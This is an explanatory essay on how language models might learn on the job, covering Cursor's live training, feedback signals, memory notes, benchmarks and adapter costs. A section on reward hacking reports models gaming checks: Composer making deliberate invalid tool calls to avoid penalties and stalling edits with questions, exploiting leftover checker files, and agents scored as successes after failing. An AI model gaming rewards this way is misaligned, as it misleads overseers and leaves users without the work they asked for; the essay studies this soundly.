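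Most feedback at work comes as words. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that real tasks rarely produce a numerical reward, and that standard reinforcement learning can't use a written complaint directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead uses the user's next message as feedback. If the channel owner replies "too slow", the model learns by self-distillation, as in the previous section, with the complaint replacing the expert's example. Applied to real conversations, this method made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities.

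A system can also combine these signals. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches one person's computer use and offers help. It scores an offer 1 if the person accepts it and 0 if they reject it. If Coco stays silent and the person's later activity suggests they could have used help, it counts the silence as a mistake too, though the researchers admit this is only a guess about what the person wanted. The model writes a better decision to replace each mistake, and the person's own device does the training while idle.

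### One verdict on a week's work

Feedback that arrives at the end of a long task is much harder to learn from. Suppose the video editor makes 100 choices in a week, each equally likely to be good or bad. The owner says only whether the week's work was acceptable, and it counts as acceptable if more than half of the choices were good.

One of those choices is whether to keep a pause before a joke. It changes the verdict only when exactly 50 of the other 99 choices are good, and the probability of that is

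C(99, 50) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.08

So if keeping the pause is right, it raises the chance of a good verdict by only 8 percentage points. To detect this, the system has to compare weeks when the editor kept the pause with weeks when it didn't. After n weeks, split evenly, the comparison has a standard error of about 1/√n. For the difference to be two standard errors, n has to be

(2 / 0.08)² = 625 weeks

That is twelve years. If the owner judged each group of ten choices separately, it would take about 66 weeks, and if the owner commented on the pause itself, it might take only one week.

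The calculation somewhat understates how fast the system could learn, because the same 625 weeks would also provide evidence about the other 99 choices. 625 copies of the editor could collect that evidence in a single week if all their owners wanted the same thing.

A human editor would watch the video again and work out what went wrong, so they wouldn't need twelve years. Cursor has a partial substitute for this. Cursor says that practice tasks for its Composer model can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistake among hundreds of actions hardly affects the final reward. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. It then moves the model's probabilities for that one step towards what they would have been with the hint.

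This could greatly shorten the 625 weeks, but something has to find the mistake first. Unlike a missing tool, a joke that falls flat because the pause was too short doesn't produce an error message.

The problem is likely to grow as agents take on longer jobs. In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that users usually react to its suggested edits within an hour, but they expect future agents to work for several hours before anybody checks. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. Clearer feedback should help, but it wouldn't have helped in the example above, where the owner's verdict was already accurate and the difficulty was tracing it back to one choice. Dong and colleagues say their method works over minutes to hours, and that they still need one for projects lasting days or weeks.

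### Learning to please the checker

Any automatic signal is a stand-in for what people want, and training can improve a model's score on the signal while making its work worse for people. Suppose the video editor has a checker that passes 80% of its plain cuts and 95% of its flashy ones, while viewers like 80% of the plain cuts but only 30% of the flashy ones. At first, 5% of the cuts are flashy. Each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the mix of cuts that passed, so the ratio of flashy to plain cuts rises by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.

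| | Flashy cuts | Checker passes | Viewers like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 81% | 78% |
| After 17 rounds | 50% | 87% | 55% |
| After 34 rounds | 95% | 94% | 33% |

The developer would see the checker's score rise steadily while the videos got worse. If the system trained every five hours, the whole process would take about a week. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

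When Cursor began training Composer on live use, it threw away examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those requests as failures. Tab, Cursor's completion model, has the same incentive to hold back, because making no suggestion earns zero, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion that the user will probably reject. Cursor wanted Tab to behave this way, but it didn't want Composer to avoid tasks that users had given it.

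In the other, less obvious case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

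Practice tasks have the same weakness. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a missing feature and recovered part of it from a file left behind by a code-checking program. In another, it took apart compiled Java code to reconstruct a missing component. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, so the company tries to copy a user's computer as closely as possible.

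Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but easier to catch, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. Each attempt then works like a bug report. The argument is convincing, but much less so when users can't see what went wrong.

Kongsilp tested both situations. In the shop, a separate small model with fixed weights classified each attempt as a success or failure based on the customer's reaction. One version scored politeness as approval. When a customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left with nothing, it recorded the customer as fully satisfied. Three of the five shopping models trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and their scores had collapsed by the next day.

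A revised version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five models were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached with the true score. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22 because they had too few lessons, though nearly all of those lessons were still correct.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions better can't fix this, because the customers didn't know whether the agent had succeeded.

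These were tiny models with simulated customers, and larger ones may judge their own work much better. The shopping models also learned something basic, which was to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after training with the true score as the judge, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The experiments are therefore good evidence that bad lessons can ruin a model, but much weaker evidence about how well a large model could learn a job.

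### Cursor's two live systems

Tab is the older of the two. When Cursor described it in September 2025, it was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The cycle is short mainly because the method requires it. A policy gradient estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions, and after an update the existing data come from the previous version. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can properly train the next.

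The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, but users saw fewer bad ones. If they had accepted 30% of suggestions before, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. This helps anyone who finds wrong suggestions distracting, but the model mostly got better at withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

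Composer is a more impressive case because it carries out whole tasks. Jackson and colleagues chose live data partly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In March 2026, Cursor reported that Composer's response time had fallen by 10.3%, in addition to the gains described earlier in lasting edits and user satisfaction.

These gains are modest, and they are in measures close to what the training probably rewarded. A programmer may keep an edit because it is good, or because they haven't noticed the bug in it yet. Still, the comparison used real customers, and even a 2% improvement would be hard to get that way by accident.

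Both systems meet the milestone for frequent shared updating but not the one for per-customer updating, because all users get the same weights. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training would suit versions of a model made for particular organisations, because the data already come from the people the model will serve. That is true, but one organisation would supply far less data than all users combined.

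SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product took the name Grok Build at the end of November. It isn't clear whether Composer still gets a new version every few hours. Cursor and SpaceXAI have also jointly trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of records from Cursor's editor, including records of how programmers and agents work together. The model therefore learns from use, but through periodic retraining.

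### Other companies

Tencent Cloud saw a larger improvement than Cursor. Over five months, the share of CodeBuddy's suggestions that the company's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Outside users accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions and 25.0% of the old one's, so the model hadn't only learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

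Dong and colleagues mostly used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and kept improving how they extracted, cleaned and mixed them, so the five-month rise doesn't show a model steadily learning on the job. Fifty thousand is less than 2% of the number of requests CodeBuddy's users make in one day, which suggests how much work it takes to turn raw use into good training examples. In a separate test on Python, however, results kept improving as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000.

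GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how developer feedback guided revisions to the models behind its Copilot assistant. It reports a 12% higher acceptance rate, and 20% more suggested characters that users accepted and kept. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) describes how Airbnb uses small updates to fix narrow problems in a live language model. Airbnb's main difficulty had been finding out quickly whether a change had helped. These same-day updates repair known faults, which is some way short of a model routinely learning from its work.

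| System | What it learns from | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions, every 1.5 to 2 hours | Frequent shared updating |
| Composer | Users' reactions to an agent's work, as often as every five hours | Frequent shared updating |
| Grok 4.5 | Records of programmers working with agents | Periodic retraining |
| CodeBuddy | The code that programmers finally keep | Periodic retraining |
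| GitHub Copilot | Feedback from developers | Periodic retraining |
| Airbnb's model | Small fixes for particular faults | Periodic retraining, but fast |
| Coco and Kongsilp's models | One user's reactions | Per-customer updating, in research only |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published a comparable account of updating their main models every few hours from live use. They may have less need to, since they can collect records for months and use them in the next release. Patel expects this to change. In his August 2026 predictions, he argues that if models learn mainly from use, a lab that keeps its best model to itself for four months loses four months of learning. He also thinks labs may offer discounts to customers who let them train on difficult, valuable work, or withhold their best models from those who don't. Either would get the labs more data, but they would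 still need a usable learning signal from it.

### Why code is an easy case

Programming has almost everything a system of this kind needs. Users respond to a suggestion within seconds, and the file later shows what they kept. Programs either run or fail, and many come with tests. Programmers are responsible for the result, so they have a reason to correct mistakes. They also tend to want similar things, so it is reasonable to train one model on their pooled reactions.

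Tab's volume is also hard to match. It handles about 4,600 requests a second, or 500 in roughly a tenth of a second, while the channel owner takes six months to make 500 corrections.

Even in programming, the signal isn't perfect. Dong and colleagues warn that the code programmers leave behind may be a quick compromise they intend to replace. A model that learns from that code will learn the compromise too.

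Some other jobs share part of this advantage. If the channel owner recuts a scene in the editing software, the project file records the original cut and the corrected one, much as CodeBuddy records a programmer's changes. That would be a far better signal than a thumbs-up, and it needs no extra effort from the owner. But the system still can't run a test for whether a joke is funny, and Dong and colleagues leave work that depends on taste for later research. Jobs where the customer learns the outcome late or never are harder still. A tax adviser's client may be delighted with a return in April and learn the following year that it was wrong.

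This makes Cursor's success a poor guide to when the same thing will happen in most white-collar work. Patel's milestone covers every such job, including those where nobody knows for months whether the work was good. Human employees face that delay too, and cope partly by judging their own work as they go. To do the same, a model would need the reliable self-verification that Greenblatt listed as missing in 2025.

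## Written notes and long context as a substitute for changing the weights

A company can avoid both noisy training data and forgetting if it leaves the weights unchanged and saves what the model learns as text. A bad note is easier to find and delete than a bad weight update, and the same notes will still work with next year's model. Most AI agents that learn from their work already do this. How well it works will affect how soon companies bother to change the weights.

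The simplest method is to keep the whole history of instructions, attempts and corrections in the context window. When the window fills up, most agents use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. A memory file lasts longer. The agent edits it while working, and the software loads it at the start of the next session. If the file gets too big to load, the software can search it and load only the notes that look relevant.

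A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, often with code, and the agent opens it only when that kind of task comes up. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists several similar earlier systems. Voyager, for example, built a library of small programs as it explored a simulated world, and Agent Workflow Memory turned successful attempts into procedures. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has suggested that long context, a memory file and skills are all an agent needs. The agent would save useful feedback in the file and turn any section that grows too long into a skill. Some agents also search through old projects.

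The channel owner's 500 corrections would fit easily in a modern context window. At 100 tokens each, they come to 50,000 tokens, and the largest windows hold one or two million. But if the AI video editor uses 300,000 tokens on each video, the 50 videos it edits in six months come to 15 million tokens, and only a small part of that work would fit.

### One correction, eleven weeks later

Suppose that in week 3 a guest describes her father's death, and the editor trims the silence afterwards to half a second. The owner restores the full three seconds and comments, "Give this room." In week 14, another guest talks about losing his business. A good human assistant would leave in the silence after his story without being asked.

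For the AI editor to do the same, it first has to notice that the comment was about more than one clip. Otherwise it will fix the clip without writing the lesson in the file. It also has to make the note neither too specific nor too general. "Keep the silence at 14:32" is useless in any other video, and "leave silences long" would ruin the comedy.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from applying lessons too widely. An agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which the same families of tasks recurred, and it saved instructions that had passed a test. Its average score was 0.816 when it used each instruction only within the family it came from, compared with 0.713 when it used every instruction everywhere. In a further 27 sequences of tasks, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a shared memory but only 0.055 higher than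 a memory that was never updated, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that was never updated.

Even a well-worded note has to keep its meaning until week 14. As the file grows, the agent will shorten it, and "leave room after something painful" may turn into "prefers slower pacing". If each weekly rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that it is preserved through eleven rewrites is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly consolidated its own notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the model did worse than it would have with no notes. The survey attributes this to the accumulated rewriting rather than any single bad note.

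By week 14 the agent also has to find the note, and a search for "bankruptcy" may miss one filed under "grief". Then it has to act on what it finds, which is difficult. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 1,899 tasks that required using new rules, facts or procedures from a supplied text. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%.

These failures had little to do with the size of the context window. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the texts averaged about 10,400 tokens. Of the requirements it traced, 72% were stated outright and only 0.4% were impossible to work out from the material. The researchers tried twelve methods of searching, reorganising, reflecting on and checking the text, and none helped much. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds images, also separates finding information from learning to use it. However, GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and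 newer models may be much better at this.

To get the week-14 silence right, the editor has to notice, word, keep, find and apply the lesson, so the success rates of the five steps multiply. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the editor gets the silence right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 98% each, that rises to 90%. Fairly small improvements in a model could therefore make its notes seem to start working quite suddenly.

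Changing the weights would remove only some of these risks. An editor with updated weights wouldn't have to search for the lesson, but something would still have to notice it in week 3 and work out how widely it applied.

### The case for context, and the saxophone

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, answered Patel in August 2025 by calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thought the tools had disappointed Patel because nobody gives a model the full context of their job. Lambert himself had never tried loading everything he had written on his site into a model, though it came to only 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. He expected models to handle this kind of context better in 2026 and to seem to adapt rapidly in 2027. He didn't expect them to learn as people do, and thought trying to make them do so was a mistake.

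In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said that when he started a complex project, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier ones for similar problems. It might find that a dataset in an unrelated project two months before had needed an unusual preparation step, and plan for it. Ball found it hard to see why this wasn't learning on the job. It is a good example, but programming suits the method unusually well, because the old code and its error messages are all there to search. In other work the reason for a decision may never have been written down, as with the channel owner who wanted three seconds of silence.

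The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in the same month that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, that this would be "plenty good enough", and that it would be clear within the year. His main argument was that developers release a better model every few months, and a customer whose lessons are stored in the old model's weights must then retrain or stay a version behind, while a text file can be moved to the new model in seconds. This is a strong argument against an adapter built up through a year of successive updates, but it is weaker when the provider has kept the original corrections and can train a new adapter on them, though it has to pay for that with each new model.

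Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, argued that using context is closer to changing weights than it looks. A simplified case shows what he means. Suppose a small network has seen several clips, each with a description xᵢ and a correct pause yᵢ. If its weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

For a new clip x, it then predicts a pause of

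w · x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

Attention is the part of a language model that retrieves information from the context. It compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up the information stored about them, giving more weight to the closest matches. In its simplest form, this is exactly the sum on the right, so a frozen model with the clips in its context gives the same answer as a network that took one training step on them.

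The equivalence holds only for this simplified layer and a single step, and it ends when the clips leave the context. Hammond expects developers to find a way to turn the temporary state into a small, lasting weight change, but he thinks they may not gain much from it while better base models keep arriving.

In August 2026, Patel made a stronger version of the saxophone argument. He argued that even an infinite line of beginners passing on their notes could not write a text that would let the next student play well on the first attempt. He thinks the same is true of many workplace skills.

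He is surely right about the saxophone, but the analogy leaves out two things that an agent can do. It can keep the full record of earlier attempts in its context, if the record fits, while the student gets only notes. It can also leave its successor a working program, whereas a student can't hand on the physical skill of playing. In one set of experiments on unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for getting through a maze, for fighting and for predicting how patrols would move. A later session could run those programs without having to work them out again.

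That helps most with skills that someone can write as code. Knowing how long a silence should last is much more like playing the saxophone, which is hard to learn from written notes.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran an experiment that comes close to testing Patel's claim. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game with up to 21 objectives in the part they played. They could take notes and knew only the last fifth of their games would count. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games.

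Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide was much better than the notes of an infinite line of beginners, but it raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, while the player who wrote it had scored 20.

Much of the difference was in basic tactics. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and the day ends when they run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 a round and got fewer than eight rounds. Knowing that fatigue matters didn't make them good at avoiding it, as Patel would predict. But a later guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was how the advice was written.

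The models also explored too little. There are 32 basic combinations of starting cards, and the choice can double the highest possible score. Yet some models used the same combination in every practice game, so they had no results from the others to record in their notes.

Within a few months this picture had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a better measure of learning:

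learning score = (best of two scored games after eight practice games) − (best of two games with no practice)

At the time of an outside audit in July, these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Their weights were still frozen, so the improvement came from better use of notes and summaries. Five objectives out of 21 is a real gain, but the extra practice made little difference when Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games instead of 10. A person might need to play dozens of times to master the game and would keep improving for much of that time.

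The firm Generality Labs, which did the audit, found that agents often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and didn't correct contradictions in them. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to see whether models would do this without being told. Epoch's results may therefore understate what a company could get with better software.

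More context didn't always help, either. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarized its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the context window was almost full, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary.

GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump in total score. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. Finding a trick and reusing it is a kind of learning, but a benchmark that one trick can beat doesn't measure much of a player's other skill.

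### What the notes leave out

Another set of games shows how much an agent can lose when it has to rely on written notes. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of carrying information forward within a game. In one, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations.

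At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with preserved reasoning. Across all settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with notes and from 96.7% to 99.9% with preserved reasoning. Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording positions, rules and plans in its notes, but it still lost a good deal of the information it needed.

This supports Patel's view that notes leave out something important, but it is also evidence against the idea that only new weights can supply what is missing. With its reasoning preserved, the frozen model learned the rules of each game quickly enough to use fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. However, the games are short and completely predictable, and preserving a few hours of reasoning is far easier than preserving six months of it.

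Other game results are weaker evidence of learning. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. Its author is interested in games mainly as a way to measure whether an agent improves over several hours of trial and error. But finishing a game once doesn't show how much the agent improved while playing, and Pokémon is so well known that the models' training data probably included a great deal about it.

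Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, has the same problem. In August the blog reported that one specially built agent had won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI reported that by October leading models won over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that six months earlier the best models had struggled to win at all. Most of that progress came from replacing the models with better ones, whereas learning on the job would require the same model to improve by playing.

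### Tests closer to a job

Khoja and Hiscott gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zeros for memory in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made continual learning after deployment one of its eight indicators of progress on AI's current limitations. Newer benchmarks try to measure how much an agent learns.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating it. They wrote sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with confusing table names, and earns more for using fewer queries. An agent that works out the naming system early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, and the agent has to notice that part of what it learned is now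 wrong.

Each agent also attempted every problem with no memory of the others. The researchers divided its improvement by the most it could have improved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent saves 40% of its queries without memory and 55% with it, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had an average gain of 25.4%, and the newer Opus 4.7 had 19.5%.

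Sonnet 4.6 gained less, 18.2%, when it kept a notepad instead. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other. The researchers concluded that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, which is true of most of their comparisons. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories at each step, gained 20.2% and the full history gained 20.1%, effectively a tie given margins of error of 6 to 9 points.

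Plain context also had the advantage that the sequences contained only tens of problems, so the full history usually fitted. Over a six-month job it wouldn't, and the agent would need some kind of summary or search. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was the best at carrying old knowledge into a changed situation, although it was slower to absorb anything new.

Agents often kept wrong early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them. In the disease studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because they relied on misleading correlations, though experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable. Here the agents failed to draw the right lesson, so a better place to store it wouldn't have helped.

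*Continual Learning Exam* is more like a real job. To isolate learning, the researchers suggest running the same agents with their notes wiped before each ladder, but nobody did this. They did compare runs with and without feedback and a second attempt after a failure. Together, these two raised the median agent's completion rate by 5.3 points, and Claude Code with Opus 5 went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

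The grading is also strict. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent with a 98% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 58% of the time, even if it forgot nothing.

The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models, an agent program called Hermes-Agent completed 28.2% of assignments on average, and another called OpenClaw completed 16.8%. The programs differ in more than how they handle memory, but the gap suggests that developers could improve agents a lot without changing the weights.

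Epoch AI's tests on its own work are the most realistic, but they measure learning least directly. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general AI capabilities.

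A lack of on-the-job learning could explain these results, since an employee has had months to learn what Epoch AI considers a good article. But Epoch AI also reported in October that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably and failed on more open-ended ones, a weakness that a new employee could have on the first day. To isolate the effect of learning, Epoch AI would have to give one model a long series of similar assignments with feedback and compare it with the same model starting fresh each time.

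| Test | Comparison | Main result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Same agent without memory | Best gain 25.4% | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agent that never updates its memory | 0.055 higher with separate memories | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | None without memory | 47.7% of assignments passed | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
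| Earthborne Rangers | Two games without practice | Up to 5 more objectives out of 21 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Notes against preserved reasoning | 62.7% against 98.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | None without memory | No model met the employee standard | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The tests that best isolate learning in professional work used models from the first half of 2026. On the board game, models of that age learned nothing measurable, while those available in October clearly did. Asawa and colleagues would probably find higher gains if they repeated their test today. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) finds that agents keep making the same errors and can't reliably improve over long deployments.

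### How better notes could change the dates

Better notes reduce what a company can earn by changing the weights. Suppose ten of the channel owner's twenty weekly corrections repeat something the owner has said before, and a trained adapter would prevent nine of those ten. With no other memory, the adapter saves the owner nine corrections a week. If a good memory file already prevents eight, the adapter saves only one more. The provider spends just as much to train and test the adapter, but the owner has much less reason to pay for it.

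This could delay per-customer updating by years in jobs where most lessons are easy to put into words. It would matter less in jobs that depend on judgement or taste. If notes prevented only two of the ten repeats, the adapter would still prevent another seven.

Better notes could also make weight updates easier. A model that uses its notes better should be a better teacher for self-distillation, and corrections that the agent has already cleaned up and tested are better training data than raw conversations. A company might therefore start with notes and later train on the ones that prove useful, much as Hammond expects.

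How notes affect a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts as continual learning. If any lasting improvement from experience is enough, Opus 5.5's progress at Earthborne Rangers already qualifies, and a company could truthfully advertise continual learning without changing any weights. Such a product wouldn't count under the Manifold market's rules, which exclude saved notes. Patel's milestone depends only on how well the AI learns, so a frozen model with excellent notes could meet it if his saxophone analogy turns out to be wrong. Better notes could therefore lead to human-level learning on the job sooner but delay per-customer weight updates.

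## What stands between a working method and a public release

Suppose an AI lab finds a way for a model to learn from ordinary work by updating its weights, including lessons that notes leave out. Before the channel owner can use the method, the lab must be able to run it at a sensible price, settle how it may use the owner's footage, and trust the model to stay safe as it changes. That could take a few weeks or several years, depending largely on which of the four milestones the method is meant to reach.

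### Why customers share one set of weights

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and fetching is the slower step. Providers therefore process many conversations in a batch, so that one fetch serves all of them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, compares this to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready. Each trip produces one more token for every conversation in the batch.

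For a batch of B conversations, the two steps take roughly

fetching time = N_total / memory speed

arithmetic time = B × N_active / arithmetic speed

N_total is the number of weights in the model. N_active is the number it uses for any one token, which is much smaller in a model like DeepSeek V3. The chips work efficiently once the arithmetic takes at least as long as the fetching, so

B ≥ (arithmetic speed / memory speed) × (N_total / N_active)

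Pope puts the first ratio at about 300 on most graphics chips and the second at 8 for DeepSeek V3, which gives an efficient batch of 2,400. Patel uses the same figure, which is probably a minimum. Pope says providers tend to go two or three times higher in practice. He also says the model has 700 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active. Using that ratio, about 19, instead of 8 would raise the efficient batch to about 5,700.

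If the channel owner has a private copy of all the weights, no other customer can share the fetch. With 100 conversations running at once, each token would then cost about 24 times as much as in a batch of 2,400. With only one conversation, it would cost about 300 times as much. The formula gives 2,400 times, but that is too high because the chips need to fetch only the active weights to write a single token. Patel estimates a hundredfold or more, and Pope says serving without batches can be a thousand times worse.

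If the shared model costs a dollar per million tokens and the AI video editor writes 300,000 tokens for each of two videos a week, the weekly bill is 60 cents. A hundredfold cost penalty raises it to $60. Many channels would pay $60 for a week's editing, but probably not if a shared model with a good notes file did nearly as well for 60 cents.

A bank with 10,000 employees, each running a few agents, could fill its own batches, so Patel expects private weights to favour large organisations. Serving cost delays per-customer updating much more for individuals and small firms than for big companies. This cost hardly affects periodic retraining or frequent shared updating, because everyone uses the same weights. Patel's milestone for human-level learning has no price limit.

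### What adapters save, and what they may not hold

Adapters avoid most of this cost. Customer i's output from one table of weights is

W′x = Wx + γBᵢ(Aᵢx)

The chips can calculate Wx for all customers at once and then add each customer's small correction. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, an adapter is usually 10 to 100 megabytes, and one graphics chip can serve hundreds of customised versions of a model.

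The corrections add some cost, because the chips have to fetch them too. At 100 megabytes each, 2,400 different adapters come to 240 gigabytes. DeepSeek V3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at half a byte each, so the chips would have about two-thirds more to fetch. Even a two-thirds price increase would be tiny compared with a hundredfold penalty. A very large model might need bigger adapters, though.

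Researchers are still working on how to serve many adapters efficiently. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this and lists long-term memory and personalisation among its uses. Without such a system, each customised model needs its own hardware. Doubleword, which makes software for running models, thinks this is probably why providers charge more per token for customised models.

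The idea of one adapter per person is at least two years old. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) gave each user a small module that stored their history. Cost alone therefore can't explain why per-customer updating still exists only in early form.

Adapters may also have too little capacity for some uses. The one in the earlier example can shift a table's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,000. That may be enough to learn one owner's taste in pauses. But a company with ten billion tokens of documents has about 40 gigabytes of text, 400 times the size of a large adapter, and may also want the model to learn an unfamiliar field. Patel's hundredfold penalty applies only if this kind of knowledge requires changing the full weights, which is still unsettled. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024), a survey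 of adapters and similar methods, warns that designs developed on smaller models may not work as well on larger ones.

### Starting again with each new model

An adapter is a set of changes to a particular model's weights. If it lowers a weight from 0.50 to 0.40, subtracting the same 0.10 is useless in a new model where that weight is 0.90 and has a different function. The new model's tables of weights may also be a different size. DigitalOcean therefore tells customers that an adapter must have been trained on one of the base models a platform supports.

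The retraining that Mowshowitz warned about is manageable if the provider has kept everyone's corrections. At ten minutes per adapter, 1,000 machines could retrain 100,000 customers' adapters in about 17 hours. Checking the retrained adapters is harder, because the new editor will have learned slightly different things from the same corrections, and its owner may be the only person who can notice the differences.

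Some kinds of experience also transfer to a new model better than others. A record of the original cut and the owner's version can train any model, but a record of the owner rejecting the old model's suggestion is less useful, because the new model might never have made that suggestion. Cursor collects fresh data after every update for much the same reason. If an adapter needs three weeks of new reactions and the base model changes every three months, the customer spends nearly a quarter of the time with an editor that has not finished adapting.

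This mostly delays per-customer updating. It could also complicate a test of human-level learning, since a model might be obsolete before it had spent six months in the job. The lab would have to keep the old model running or show that what it had learned carried over to the new one. Frequent shared updating is less affected, because the developer already has everyone's data and can apply the useful part to the new model before releasing it.

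### Footage that the owner can't take back

The channel owner's raw footage contains things that viewers never see. A guest might name a former business partner and then ask the owner to cut the name. If the AI editor learns from the whole recording, that name could end up in its weights.

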